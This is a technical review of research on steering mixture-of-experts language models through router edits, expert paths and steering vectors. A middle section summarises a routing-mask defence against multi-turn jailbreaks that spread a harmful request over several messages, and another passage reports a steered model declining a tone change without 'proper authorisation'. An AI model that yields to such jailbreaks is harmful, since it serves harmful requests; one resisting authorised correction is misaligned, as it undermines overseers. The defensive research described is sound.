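Suppressing planning works better than suppressing reflection, the behaviour that checks earlier work. Wang and colleagues say this is because each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me compute it directly". When they suppressed reflection experts, the model expressed fewer doubts but still started new rounds. In the unsteered models, 82% to 88% of planning sentences came after the first answer.

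They tested this explanation by cutting each solution from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B just after its first answer and steering only one side of the cut. Suppression before the cut had little effect, reducing the tokens needed to reach the first answer from 441 to 422. Suppression only after the cut reproduced the token savings from steering throughout. It also raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, although the same model gained only 0.4 points on MATH500 in the main test. Some of the larger gain may come from the token limit, since a model that is still checking when it reaches the limit may never give its final answer.

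The researchers then took 314 points in the unsteered solutions where the model had already given its first answer and was about to begin a new stage. From each point, they generated continuations under different routing, using the same random seed. They classified the first planning sentence of each continuation with a keyword search.

| Planning experts | Plans to finish | Plans a new approach | Reasoning ends within about 170 tokens |
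|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Suppressed throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Suppressed only beforehand | 43 | 21 | 6% |

Suppressing these experts changed what the model planned but did not stop it from planning, and the effect faded when the researchers lifted the suppression. This is good evidence that the experts influence the decision to continue, but "planning experts" is a misleading name for them. Wang and colleagues also caution that an expert's association with a behaviour doesn't establish what the expert controls.

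Engmann and colleagues found that selection statistics don't predict the effect of removing an expert, which is compatible with these results. They removed only a few experts at a time from a single layer, where other experts could compensate. Suppressing 200 experts across the model leaves fewer experts to compensate, and a small bias repeated over thousands of tokens can change when a solution ends while barely changing the average loss.

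### Choosing experts by thinking markers or by domain

RICE, one of the methods that Do and colleagues used for comparison, looks for experts associated with the markers that open and close a model's written reasoning. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) describes how it ranks experts by normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI = log[p(e, m) / (p(e) p(m))] / (−log p(e, m))

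p(e) is the share of tokens on which the expert runs, p(m) is the share that are markers, and p(e, m) is the share that are markers on which the expert runs. The score is 0 if the two events are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

This measure ranks experts differently from the selection difference. Suppose that 1% of tokens are markers. An expert that runs on half of the markers and 10% of all tokens has an nPMI of 0.30, while one that runs on a quarter of the markers and 0.5% of all tokens has an nPMI of 0.65. The selection difference, taken against all tokens, reverses this order, with 0.40 for the first expert and 0.245 for the second. RICE then gives the two highest-ranked experts more weight. It has no deactivation step and needs a model that uses such markers.

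The RICE paper reports that the experts it identifies transfer across scientific domains. Do and colleagues found less transfer when they applied RICE to models smaller than the very large reasoning models it was designed for. Average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 64.4% to 54.5% in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which doesn't use thinking markers, and from 51.9% to 36.4% in the reasoning version of the same model. Do and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so their results are weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

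Do and colleagues used their own method, DSMoE, in their search for maths experts. It multiplies the router weights of a subject's highest-scoring experts, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This is gentler than SteerMoE's edit. If expert 2 in the earlier example has a gate weight of 0.38, tripling it gives 1.14 out of a new total of 1.76, which rescales to 0.65. Multiplying gate weights after selection can't bring in an expert that the router left out, but multiplying router logits before selection can if the expert's logit is positive.

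On four MMLU-Pro subjects, DSMoE raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, 3.6 in its reasoning version, 3.7 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.5 in GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers appear to have tuned the method on the test questions. They chose the experts using the text of MMLU-Pro questions (without the answers), and their reported biology result for GPT-OSS-20B is the best from their search over the number of experts and the multiplier.

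DSMoE also raised GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy across biology, physics and chemistry from 52.5% to 79.5% on GPQA-Diamond, which the researchers did not use to choose experts. Do and colleagues call this a test on non-target domains, but it covers the same subjects, so it shows transfer to new questions but doesn't show that steering toward chemistry preserves accuracy in law or history. The biology scores also appear to come from only 19 questions, since 47.4% and 84.2% correspond to 9 and 16 correct answers.

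Such large gains may come from models finishing more of their answers. Without steering, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored lower than the ordinary version on both benchmarks, which could happen if a token limit cut off its reasoning. Do and colleagues note that DSMoE can shorten reasoning, so it might raise accuracy in the same way as suppressing planning experts, without adding subject knowledge. Reporting how many answers the models completed under each method would test this.

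### Optimising a mask over all experts

Ranking experts one at a time ignores how they work together. In *MASCing* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues instead optimised a mask, which is a table with one adjustment for each expert in each layer. They first trained a small recurrent network to predict from the sequence of router logits whether the model would show the target behaviour. They then held this network fixed and used gradient descent to find a mask that pushed its prediction toward the target, with a penalty that kept most entries near zero. Finally, they set entries smaller than 0.1 to zero. At each layer, the mask changes the router logits to

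z ← z + ασS

where S is the layer's row of the mask, σ is the standard deviation of the layer's logits and α sets the strength. An expert with a positive entry becomes more likely to run, but only on tokens where its score is already close enough to the threshold. The researchers applied the mask only while the model read the prompt and left the routing of generated tokens alone. Yap's steering vectors also worked when applied only to the prompt.

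One mask was meant to protect models against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. Across seven models, it raised the share of conversations without a harmful or incoherent response from 52.5% to 83.9% on average. Against an attacker that adapted its messages to the model's replies, the share rose from 30.7% to 74.3% in three models. Another mask raised the share of political survey questions on which four models took no position from 31.8% to 75.4%. These models usually offered neutral information instead of refusing to answer.

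The training data for the defensive mask leave some doubt about what the recurrent network learned. The safe examples were single harmful instructions that the model refused, while the unsafe examples were conversations that led to a harmful response, so the two sets differ in length and format as well as outcome. A mask might therefore work by making the routing for a long conversation resemble the routing for a direct request, which the model is more likely to refuse. This would still be useful, and the defence did transfer to a different set of conversations.

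Te Lintelo and colleagues tested whether the choice of experts matters by shuffling the mask's nonzero entries among the experts within each layer, which kept the number, size and depth of the entries the same. The table gives success rates for the two models they ran this control on.

| | Phi-3.5-MoE, jailbreak defence | Qwen3-30B-A3B, jailbreak defence | Phi-3.5-MoE, political neutrality | Qwen3-30B-A3B, political neutrality |
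|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6% | 47.2% | 34.3% | 20.2% |
| Optimised mask | 80.8% | 89.2% | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| Shuffled within layers | 56.3% | 45.7% | 58.9% | 27.6% |

For jailbreak defence, the shuffled masks did slightly worse than no steering, so the effect depends on which experts are steered. For political neutrality in Phi-3.5-MoE, the shuffled mask kept more than half of the gain, so much of that gain seems to come from disturbing the right layers, regardless of which experts are favoured.

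A mask shifts the router logits, as a steering vector does, but adds nothing directly to the residual stream, so it isolates the effect of routing drift. An optimised shift changed the models' behaviour a lot, while a rearranged shift of the same size usually changed it little. The amount of drift is therefore a poor measure of its effect, as Wang, Gu and colleagues also found in merged models.

Another control replaced the recurrent network with a linear classifier on router logits averaged over the prompt. The classifier predicted the outcome of jailbreak conversations with 81% accuracy in Phi-3.5-MoE and 85% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 92% and 95% for the recurrent network. But masks built from the classifier raised the defence rate by only 0.3 and 1.3 points. Experts that help predict a behaviour may be of little use for controlling it, as with concept directions in the residual stream.

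How the chosen experts are steered matters too. As a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, SteerMoE averaged 58.4% across the seven models, about six points above no steering. When te Lintelo and colleagues kept their own method of choosing experts but forced them into the selection, as SteerMoE does, the average was 69.0%. Letting the mask shift scores gradually instead added another 15 points, more than changing how the experts were chosen did.

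The researchers tuned the strength and the penalty separately for each model and behaviour. They used a selection set that shared no prompts with the test set, and chose the most successful setting that kept side effects within five points. They also measured general ability more thoroughly than the other studies. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points on MMLU, 2.3 to 5.4 on maths word problems and 3.0 to 5.9 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE, which run only two experts per token, had the largest average losses.

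The mask's effect is sensitive to its strength. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the political mask had almost no effect up to α = 0.75, where the model took no position on about 21% of questions. At 1.25 it took no position on 91%. At 1.5 the share of harmless non-political questions it declined rose by 50 percentage points, and at 2 more than a fifth of its answers were incoherent. A mask shifts an expert's score by the same amount on every token, so many tokens may cross a routing threshold at similar strengths. The usable range also differs between models. At α = 1.5, the defence rate in Phi-3.5-MoE dropped sharply to 20%, while in Qwen3-30B-A3B it was still rising.

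## What forcing a token onto an expert path changes

Ye and colleagues found that tokens on the same expert path tend to share a function, but they did not force tokens onto different paths. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) tested this kind of forcing, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Forcing a path associated with a format changed the model's written output. Forcing a path associated with a topic made words on that topic more probable but had little effect on the output.

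### Building a path and forcing it

The researchers start with example tokens of one kind, such as religion words or the colons in clock times. At each layer in a chosen band, they find the expert that is most often the top expert for these tokens. The sequence of these experts is the target path. During generation they add a fixed bias s to the router logit of each layer's target expert e:

zₑ ← zₑ + s

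The main setting, s = 8 across 16 layers, is very strong. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding 8 multiplies the target's exponentiated score by about 2,980. In the earlier example with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0, a bias of 8 on expert 4 gives it a gate weight of 0.998 and leaves 0.002 for expert 1, whereas SteerMoE's activation rule gave expert 4 a weight of 0.50. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a top expert has a gate weight of about 0.42 without steering, and the bias raises the target's to about 0.96. The other seven selected experts share the remaining 4%, so each steered layer runs almost as if it had a single expert.

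Unlike contrast-based selection, this procedure doesn't compare the examples with other text, so it can select an expert that is used heavily on all kinds of text. The path also combines the most popular expert at each layer rather than copying the route of an actual token, so few real tokens may follow it. On average, 64% of a concept's words had the path's expert as their top expert at a given layer. If the layers were independent, fewer than one word in a thousand would follow all 16 steps. The true share is probably higher because the layers aren't independent.

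The bias adds nothing to the hidden state, so the experts at the first edited layer receive the same input they would for the same text without steering. Only the weight and replacement effects can change that layer's output. The changed output enters the residual stream, so the next layer's experts process a different input. The effect of a whole path therefore comes from changes in both routing and hidden states, even though the intervention directly changes only routing.

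### Formats and concepts

For the format test, the researchers forced a colon in code onto the path built from colons in clock times. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 in the unsteered model to 0.792, while a random path lowered it to 0.018. The share of digits is a loose measure of the format, however, because a string of repeated digits would score as highly as a list of valid times.

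For the concept test, they built a path from Chinese religion words and measured the probability of English religion words as the next token. The probability was 0.0083 with this path and 0.0012 with a random path, a 7.1-fold difference before rounding. The transfer between languages means the path does more than promote experts tied to particular English words. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that routing in the middle layers depends little on a text's language.

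The 7.1-fold figure probably overstates the gain over the unsteered model. In a later experiment, the unsteered model gave religion words a probability of 0.0029. If that baseline also applies here, the target path raised the probability about threefold and the random path more than halved it. But in a direct comparison elsewhere in the paper, the probability under the random path was 0.88 times the unsteered probability, and the difference was not significant. The size of the effect evidently depends on the prompts as well as the baseline.

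### Next-token probability and generated text

A sevenfold change in probability can leave the text almost unchanged when the starting value is so low. If religion words had a probability of 0.0083 at every position, a sampled text of 50 tokens would contain at least one about 34% of the time, compared with 6% at 0.0012. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would produce no religion words in either case as long as some other token was more likely. Researchers can therefore use next-token probability to detect influences too small to see in the text, but it is a poor guide to what a user would notice.

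*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) reports mismatches of this kind with ordinary steering vectors in the dense 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One vector was meant to make the model prefer immediate rewards. When offered a car now or a better one in a year, the steered model still wrote that it would wait. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and words for the sooner option had a combined probability of more than half, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer.

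They also found a case where steering seemed to work on a constrained test but failed in free text. A vector for corrigibility made the model choose "Yes, I authorize this change" from two options. When the researchers asked the same question without options, the steered model said it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a similar gap without steering. It compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. For the same Llama 2 model, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions in one setting.

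The format result is therefore stronger evidence of control than the concept result, because it concerns what the model wrote.

### Whether a format sustains itself

Athmaram and colleagues propose that formats appear in the output because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written the start of a time, those digits make more digits likely, and the model continues the format without further steering. A religion word has less influence on what follows. To test this, they steered only the first tokens of the output and then let the router work normally. They interpret the results as evidence that a format sustains itself once started.

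Earlier work on repetition makes the mechanism plausible. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that when a sentence recurs in a text, the probability of its words rises almost steadily with each repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traced a similar effect in language models to their training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear next. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), repetition is especially persistent with greedy decoding, so the decoding method could affect how long a forced format lasts.

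This research also complicates the proposed explanation, because repetition should make religion words more likely too. Concepts may fail to reach the text mainly because the first related word is rarely generated. In one test, the clock-time path at s = 8 gave time tokens a probability of 0.457, about 55 times what the religion path gave religion words. A fair comparison would start both targets at the same probability, or insert one religion word by hand and see whether more follow. Formats may still have an advantage, since "12:" has only a few sensible continuations, compared with thousands for "temple".

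The first-tokens test also doesn't show how the effect persists. Steering changes both the tokens the model writes and the keys and values that later tokens read through attention, and either could carry the format forward. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering vectors applied only at the last prompt token often kept much of their effect across four models and five tasks. This worked even for the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Because that format appears only at the end, there was little chance for visible repetition to reinforce it, so the altered keys and values may have carried some of the effect.

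*VERS* (2026) provides evidence for the other route. Its method steers reasoning models by editing their activations at paragraph breaks. In 789 answers, the edits strongly changed the probability of the token right after each break, but the edited states left in the cache had very little effect on the other 99% of tokens. A direct test for expert paths would be to give the first steered tokens to an unsteered model as ordinary text, so that it computes fresh keys and values. If the digits continue, the text alone can sustain them.

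### Which concepts and which layers

Athmaram and colleagues tested nine concepts, and religion and money responded most strongly. Neither the frequency of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their embeddings explained why some concepts responded more strongly than others. With only nine concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

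Steering also varied by category in a model built for this purpose. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used a router that gives each token a position and compares it with each expert's centre. Shifting the position toward an expert for time-related words raised the combined probability of those words from 0.17 to 0.49 on suitable prompts. The increase was 63% for number words, 41% for geographic words and only 7% for discourse words. Changing the routing can therefore give a concept a large share of the next-token probability, though the prompts in this test already favoured the target category.

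In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering worked mainly in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues found that the router responds least to token identity there, so it may choose experts more by meaning, which plausibly explains the effect. Later layers can also still turn the changed state into words. But the comparison between layer bands for clock times used only 20 prompts and a bias of 16, twice the main strength, and didn't test a random path for the full band. Some of the pattern could reflect how much damage such a strong bias does at different depths.

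In two other experiments on the same model family, the middle layers don't stand out. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored the original output of one MoE layer at a time. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 of 48 recovered the most. That experiment measures where a fact becomes available at the last position, so a late layer can matter most for this even if forcing a path works best in earlier layers.

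*When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choice with 32 alternative sets of experts for the same token, at one layer at a time. The alternatives came from the 32 highest-scoring experts, so switching to one is a much milder change than forcing a path. On tokens the model found hard to predict, the best alternative raised the probability of the correct continuation by 11.4 percentage points at the first layer, 12.8 at a middle layer and 20.4 at the last. The gains were largest at the last layer rather than the middle one, though choosing the best of so many options exaggerates them. In the last-layer test, almost any route predicted 79% of tokens well, and the gain on those tokens was only 0.2 points. The effect of a forced path probably also depends heavily on how certain the continuation already is.

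### Expert identity and gate weight

A bias both brings an expert into the selected set and raises its gate weight. These effects can't be fully separated, because an expert that runs at zero weight contributes nothing. A researcher can still vary either the expert or its weight while holding the other fixed.

The clock-time path shows that the effect of steering depends on the target expert's weight. At s = 6, the target was already the top expert at every steered layer, yet raising s to 8 more than tripled the probability of time tokens, from 0.139 to 0.457. If the target's weight was 0.96 at s = 8, it would have been about 0.76 at s = 6, since lowering the logit by 2 divides the ratio of its weight to the others' combined weight by 7.4.

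To test whether it matters which expert is forced, Athmaram and colleagues made a layer run the religion expert at several weights, then did the same with a randomly chosen expert. With the religion expert, the probability of religion words rose from 0.0025 at the lowest weight to 0.014 at the highest. With the random expert, it stayed at or below the unsteered value of 0.0029. They also forced experts that matched the religion expert in how often they run or in the size of their output. The table gives the probability of religion words as a multiple of the comparison.

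| Steered condition | Comparison | Main word list | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion expert, weight 0.42 | Unsteered model | 3.45 | 2.91 (not significant) |
| Religion expert, weight 0.42 | Random path | 3.91 | not given |
| Religion expert, weight 0.125 | Unsteered model | 0.95 | not given |
| Full steering | Experts matched for frequency | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Full steering | Experts matched for output size | 6.6 | 1.5 |

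So it matters which expert is used, at least when its weight is high. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because it varies a lot with the word list.

The weights of 0.42 and 0.125 are meant to represent a natural top expert and an equal share among eight. But the researchers set them before the model rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, so the religion expert actually received about 0.55 and 0.27. The effect appeared at 0.55 but not at 0.27. The natural value of 0.42 falls between the two, so it is unclear whether the religion expert would raise the probability at that weight. The interval for the lower weight, 0.49 to 1.81, also includes an increase of up to 81%, so "no effect" means only that this test didn't detect one.

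Lu and colleagues have better evidence that an individual expert can matter at a natural weight. They restored a single expert's contribution at layer 44 while holding the routing fixed. Restoring one expert recovered 51% as much as restoring the whole layer. That expert recovered more than other active experts with matching gate weights, and it kept a smaller advantage when they scaled the contributions to the same length. Restoring its contribution from a different fact did not help, so the expert was adding something specific to the fact being tested.

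### Comparing four models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated parts of the study on three other models. They counted how many of six concepts had a path of their own, and measured how much the religion path raised the probability of religion words compared with a random path. The shared experts in the table are those Engmann and colleagues list for the same models; Qwen3-30B-A3B has none.

| Model | Experts selected | Shared experts | Concepts with their own path | Religion steering |
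|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

The two models that select eight experts gave every concept its own path. The paper concludes that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path, but presents this as a correlation because the models also differ in size, training data and expert design. Even the correlation is doubtful, since the number of distinct paths and the response to steering correlate at only about 0.16 across the four models. OLMoE hardly responded despite having six distinct paths, and Qwen1.5-MoE responded more strongly with three.

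The paper suggests that DeepSeek-V2-Lite resists steering because it has many small experts and shared experts that always run. But Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert, and it can be steered. Routing does matter in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* found that the best alternative route there improved predictions on difficult tokens by 24.9 points, more than in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The value of 0.2 also means the religion path made religion words five times less likely than a random path did, which dilution alone wouldn't explain.

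Whether a model applies the softmax before or after selecting experts can distort such comparisons. OLMoE applies it before, so a large bias raises the selected experts' total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98 and greatly enlarges the layer's output. With the original bias, the clock-time path left the share of digits at 0.04. Rescaling the weights to their usual total raised the share to 0.28, while a random path produced no digits.

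This is only a partial success, because just 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The steered text was also very unlike what OLMoE would normally write. Preserving the total lowered the unmodified model's average loss on this text from 8.6 to 5.9 nats per token, but its loss on unsteered text was 0.8. A loss of 5.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3% per token, and a loss of 0.8 to about 45%. With the total preserved, the religion path did no better than the unsteered model. Only 1 of 60 outputs contained a religion word, compared with 5 without steering.

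### Whether the model relies on these paths

Forcing a path can show that the path is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. In a first test of reliance, Athmaram and colleagues removed one target expert at one layer when the router had selected it naturally, then compared this with removing a similar expert from outside the path. On 64 religion prompts, removing the target changed the probability of religion words by −0.26 percentage points relative to the control, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.62 to +0.04). For clock times, the unsteered model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%, so the test could hardly detect an effect.

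Engmann and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that other experts may compensate when one is removed. Removing every expert on the path would be a stronger test, which Athmaram and colleagues leave for future work.

The evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests that changing the routing alone can make the model write in a different format if a few chosen experts receive nearly all the gate weight across many layers, but that this shifts the topic only slightly. That may not be a general limit on routing, since te Lintelo and colleagues' optimised masks made models more politically neutral in their written answers. Athmaram and colleagues chose experts by how often they run on a concept's words, and a better way of choosing them might change the topic more.

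## How far the evidence reaches toward trillion-parameter models

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has steered two models with more than 600 billion parameters, but it published examples rather than success rates. Predictions about trillion-parameter models therefore depend mostly on how their designs differ from those of smaller models.

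### Architectures of the largest open models

The table compares three models from the earlier experiments with four much larger ones. The parameter counts for Moonshot AI's K2 series come from *Kimi K2* (2025), and ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* describes the experts of a later version. The other figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, ApX's third-party listing of the Mistral model, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a South Korean model.

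| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts | Selected | Shared | Width | Experts ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | 6.25% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4,096 | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 128 | 4 | 1 | 7,168 | 1.8% |
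| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | 7,168 | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 | 7,168 | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | 7,168 | 12.5% |

The successor to Mistral Large 3 is also an open-weight MoE model, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters and using 49 billion per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's expert layers as those of DeepSeek-V3 with minor adjustments.

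The last column gives the largest share of a random direction's squared length that the router can be expected to respond to. Kimi K2.6 has 33 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B but a slightly lower ratio, because its residual stream is wider. Size alone therefore doesn't make a router respond to more of a steering vector. Kimi K3 has the highest ratio in the table, twice that of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its experts work in a compressed space of 3,584 dimensions. If its router reads that space through a linear map, the router still has only 896 rows and can respond to at most 896 dimensions of the full stream, so the limit is still 12.5%.

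### Which differences could matter

The table gives the likely effect of each difference. Only the large contribution of shared experts has been measured, and the other effects are based on argument.

| Difference | Linear probes | Steering vectors | Expert-level steering | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and smaller experts | Little change | More frequent but smaller expert swaps | Harder to identify the right experts | Argument |
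| Shared experts | Little change | Less disrupted by swaps | Weaker | Contribution measured, effects argued |
| Sigmoid scores with a selection bias | Little change | Shifts shared by all logits can swap experts | A large logit bias gives less control | Argument |
| Low-precision weights | May need retraining | Nearly tied experts may swap | Selection rates may shift | Argument |
| New residual pathways | More than one place to read | May not persist through later layers | Little direct change | Argument |

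Each layer has 960 possible swaps between a selected and an unselected expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3,008 in Kimi K2.6 and 14,080 in Kimi K3. If the logits cover a similar range, the gaps between neighbouring experts will be narrower in the Kimi models, and a weak steering vector will cause more swaps. But when the gate weights sum to 1, the lowest-weighted selected expert in Kimi K3 can supply at most a sixteenth of the routed output. Many small swaps may average out better than the few large ones in Mixtral, so Kimi K3 could respond more smoothly to steering.

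Finding which experts to steer is harder in trillion-parameter models because each expert runs on a smaller share of tokens and there are more experts to test. An average expert runs on one token in 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in 48 in Kimi K2.6 and one in 56 in Kimi K3, so a researcher would need 3 to 3.5 times as much text to see each Kimi expert run as often. Kimi K2.6 has 23,040 routed experts and Kimi K3 has 82,432. A test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts by chance and about 82 of Kimi K3's.

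### Shared experts

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much neurons in 13 MoE models contributed directly to the words of an answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons and called an expert "key" for a task if it contained one of these neurons in at least 60% of the examples. In the models with shared experts, the ten experts that qualified most often on MMLU were all shared experts. Shared experts were also heavily overrepresented among the experts important to several tasks.

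This result is partly due to the method, though the shared expert's contribution is real. A shared expert runs on every token, so it has more chances to qualify, and its output is added at full weight, while a routed expert's output is scaled down by its gate weight. If a shared expert supplies much of what a layer adds, a steering vector can change that part without any risk that the router will replace the expert, but expert-level steering cannot control it through the router.

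That would make large models with shared experts better suited to steering vectors than to expert-level steering. The evidence from Athmaram and colleagues' comparison of four smaller models is mixed. The balance also depends on the size of the shared expert's output, which a count of experts doesn't show.

### Sigmoid scores and selection biases

Some routers apply the sigmoid function σ to each logit separately instead of applying a softmax to all of them. The router then selects the experts with the highest values of σ(zᵢ) + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a bias that helps to balance the load. If the gate weights leave out the bias and sum to 1, they are

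gᵢ = σ(zᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(zⱼ), with j running over the selected experts.

A copy of Kimi K2.5's configuration on Hugging Face turns on the setting that rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to 1. With this setting, the logits of unselected experts can't change the size of the output, whereas in OLMoE they can.

The sigmoid changes which steering vectors are router-blind. With a softmax and no selection bias, raising every logit by the same amount has no effect on routing. Suppose a sigmoid router gives experts 2 and 3 logits of 1.5 and 1.4, and expert 3 has a selection bias of 0.01. With the bias added, their scores are 0.818 and 0.812, so expert 2 ranks higher. If a steering vector raises both logits by 1, the scores become 0.924 and 0.927, and expert 3 ranks higher. The centred split that Labzin and colleagues used would miss this swap because it discards the component shared by all the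 logits. The original split keeps that component, so it is safer here.

A sigmoid router also limits how much of the gate weight one expert can take. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a logit bias of 8 gave the target expert about 96% of the gate weight. A sigmoid score can't exceed 1, so if the other seven selected experts each scored 0.5, the same bias would give the target at most 1/4.5, or 22%. Athmaram and colleagues detected no effect from the religion expert even at 27%, so their method would probably need to edit the gate weights directly in a model with a sigmoid router.

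Raising the separate selection bias bᵢ makes an expert run more often without directly increasing its gate weight. Researchers could use this to more easily separate the effect of which experts run from the effect of how much weight each one has.

None of this should much affect a probe on the residual stream, and a router probe can still use the logits from before the sigmoid. The selection bias is the same for every token, so it contains no information about the text.

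### Low precision and new residual pathways

Many large models have low-precision versions that save memory, such as the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 3. Rounding the weights causes small changes in the hidden states and router logits, which are most likely to alter the routing when two experts are nearly tied. A researcher could measure this by running the same text through the 8-bit and 16-bit versions and comparing the selected experts. Until someone does, it is safest to train probes and compute steering vectors on the same version of the model they will be applied to.

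Changes to the residual stream may matter more, because both probes and steering vectors depend on it. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel residual streams, and each layer reads a mixture of them and writes back to them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined this design in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and a width of 4,096. According to the paper's subtitle, the mixing between streams is close to the identity, so each stream mostly keeps its own contents.

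A researcher therefore has to choose which streams to probe and steer. A probe could read either the mixture entering one layer (4,096 numbers) or all four streams (16,384 numbers). A steering vector added to only one stream would mostly stay there and have little effect on layers that read from the others. Adding it to all four would be closer to ordinary steering. The study's interventions changed how the model reads, writes and mixes the streams, so they did not test concept steering.

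Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3's layers as reading earlier layers' residual streams through an attention score, so a later layer can give some earlier layers more weight than others instead of receiving a plain sum. A vector added at layer 10 might reach layer 30 almost unchanged for one token and hardly at all for another. The vector could also change the attention scores, and RARE's correction wouldn't prevent this because it restores only the router's input.

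### What scaling laws predict for probes

Wu and Wei give some reason to expect truth probes to work well on larger models. In dense Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error (1 − AUROC) of a probe that reads every layer followed

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

with N in billions. Extending this line to a trillion parameters gives an error of 0.033. At 32 billion, the active size of Kimi K2, it gives 0.070. If a model like Kimi K2 fell between dense models of its total and active sizes, as two smaller MoE models did in a test with a simpler probe, its error would lie in this range.

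Going from 72 billion to a trillion parameters is a 14-fold extrapolation. Wu and Wei tested a longer one, using models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the error of the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction was within 0.02 in 73% of the settings they tried. However, being off by 0.02 is a lot for a prediction of 0.033. All of these models were also dense and from one family. Kimi K2 uses only 3% of its parameters on each token, compared with 9% and 15% in the two smaller MoE models, and a sparser model might behave more like a dense model with as many parameters as it uses per token.

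Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The number needed to get halfway from chance to the lowest achievable error fell from about 8,200 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 in the largest. If this continued, collecting labels would be a minor problem at a trillion parameters. The best single layer to probe was always 64% to 80% of the way through the network. In Kimi K2.6, which has 61 layers, that would be roughly layers 39 to 49, a reasonable place to start a search.

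### Direct evidence from very large models

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning and the other on maths, then steered the model by strengthening individual features. In one example, they strengthened a division feature while the model answered "What is 1024 times 2?". In another, strengthening a quick-answer feature shortened the model's reasoning about the meaning of life.

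Steering failed when Goodfire applied it from the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It worked only after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of the model's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. In the model Yap steered, by contrast, the prompt was the effective place to steer. The best token positions evidently have to be found separately for each model. A test that steers only the first few generated tokens could fail on DeepSeek-R1 even with a good vector.

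The researchers also found that steering some features too strongly returned the model to its original behaviour, and that the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire had not seen this return in models without reasoning training, so it suggests that reasoning models detect and correct disturbances to their internal state.

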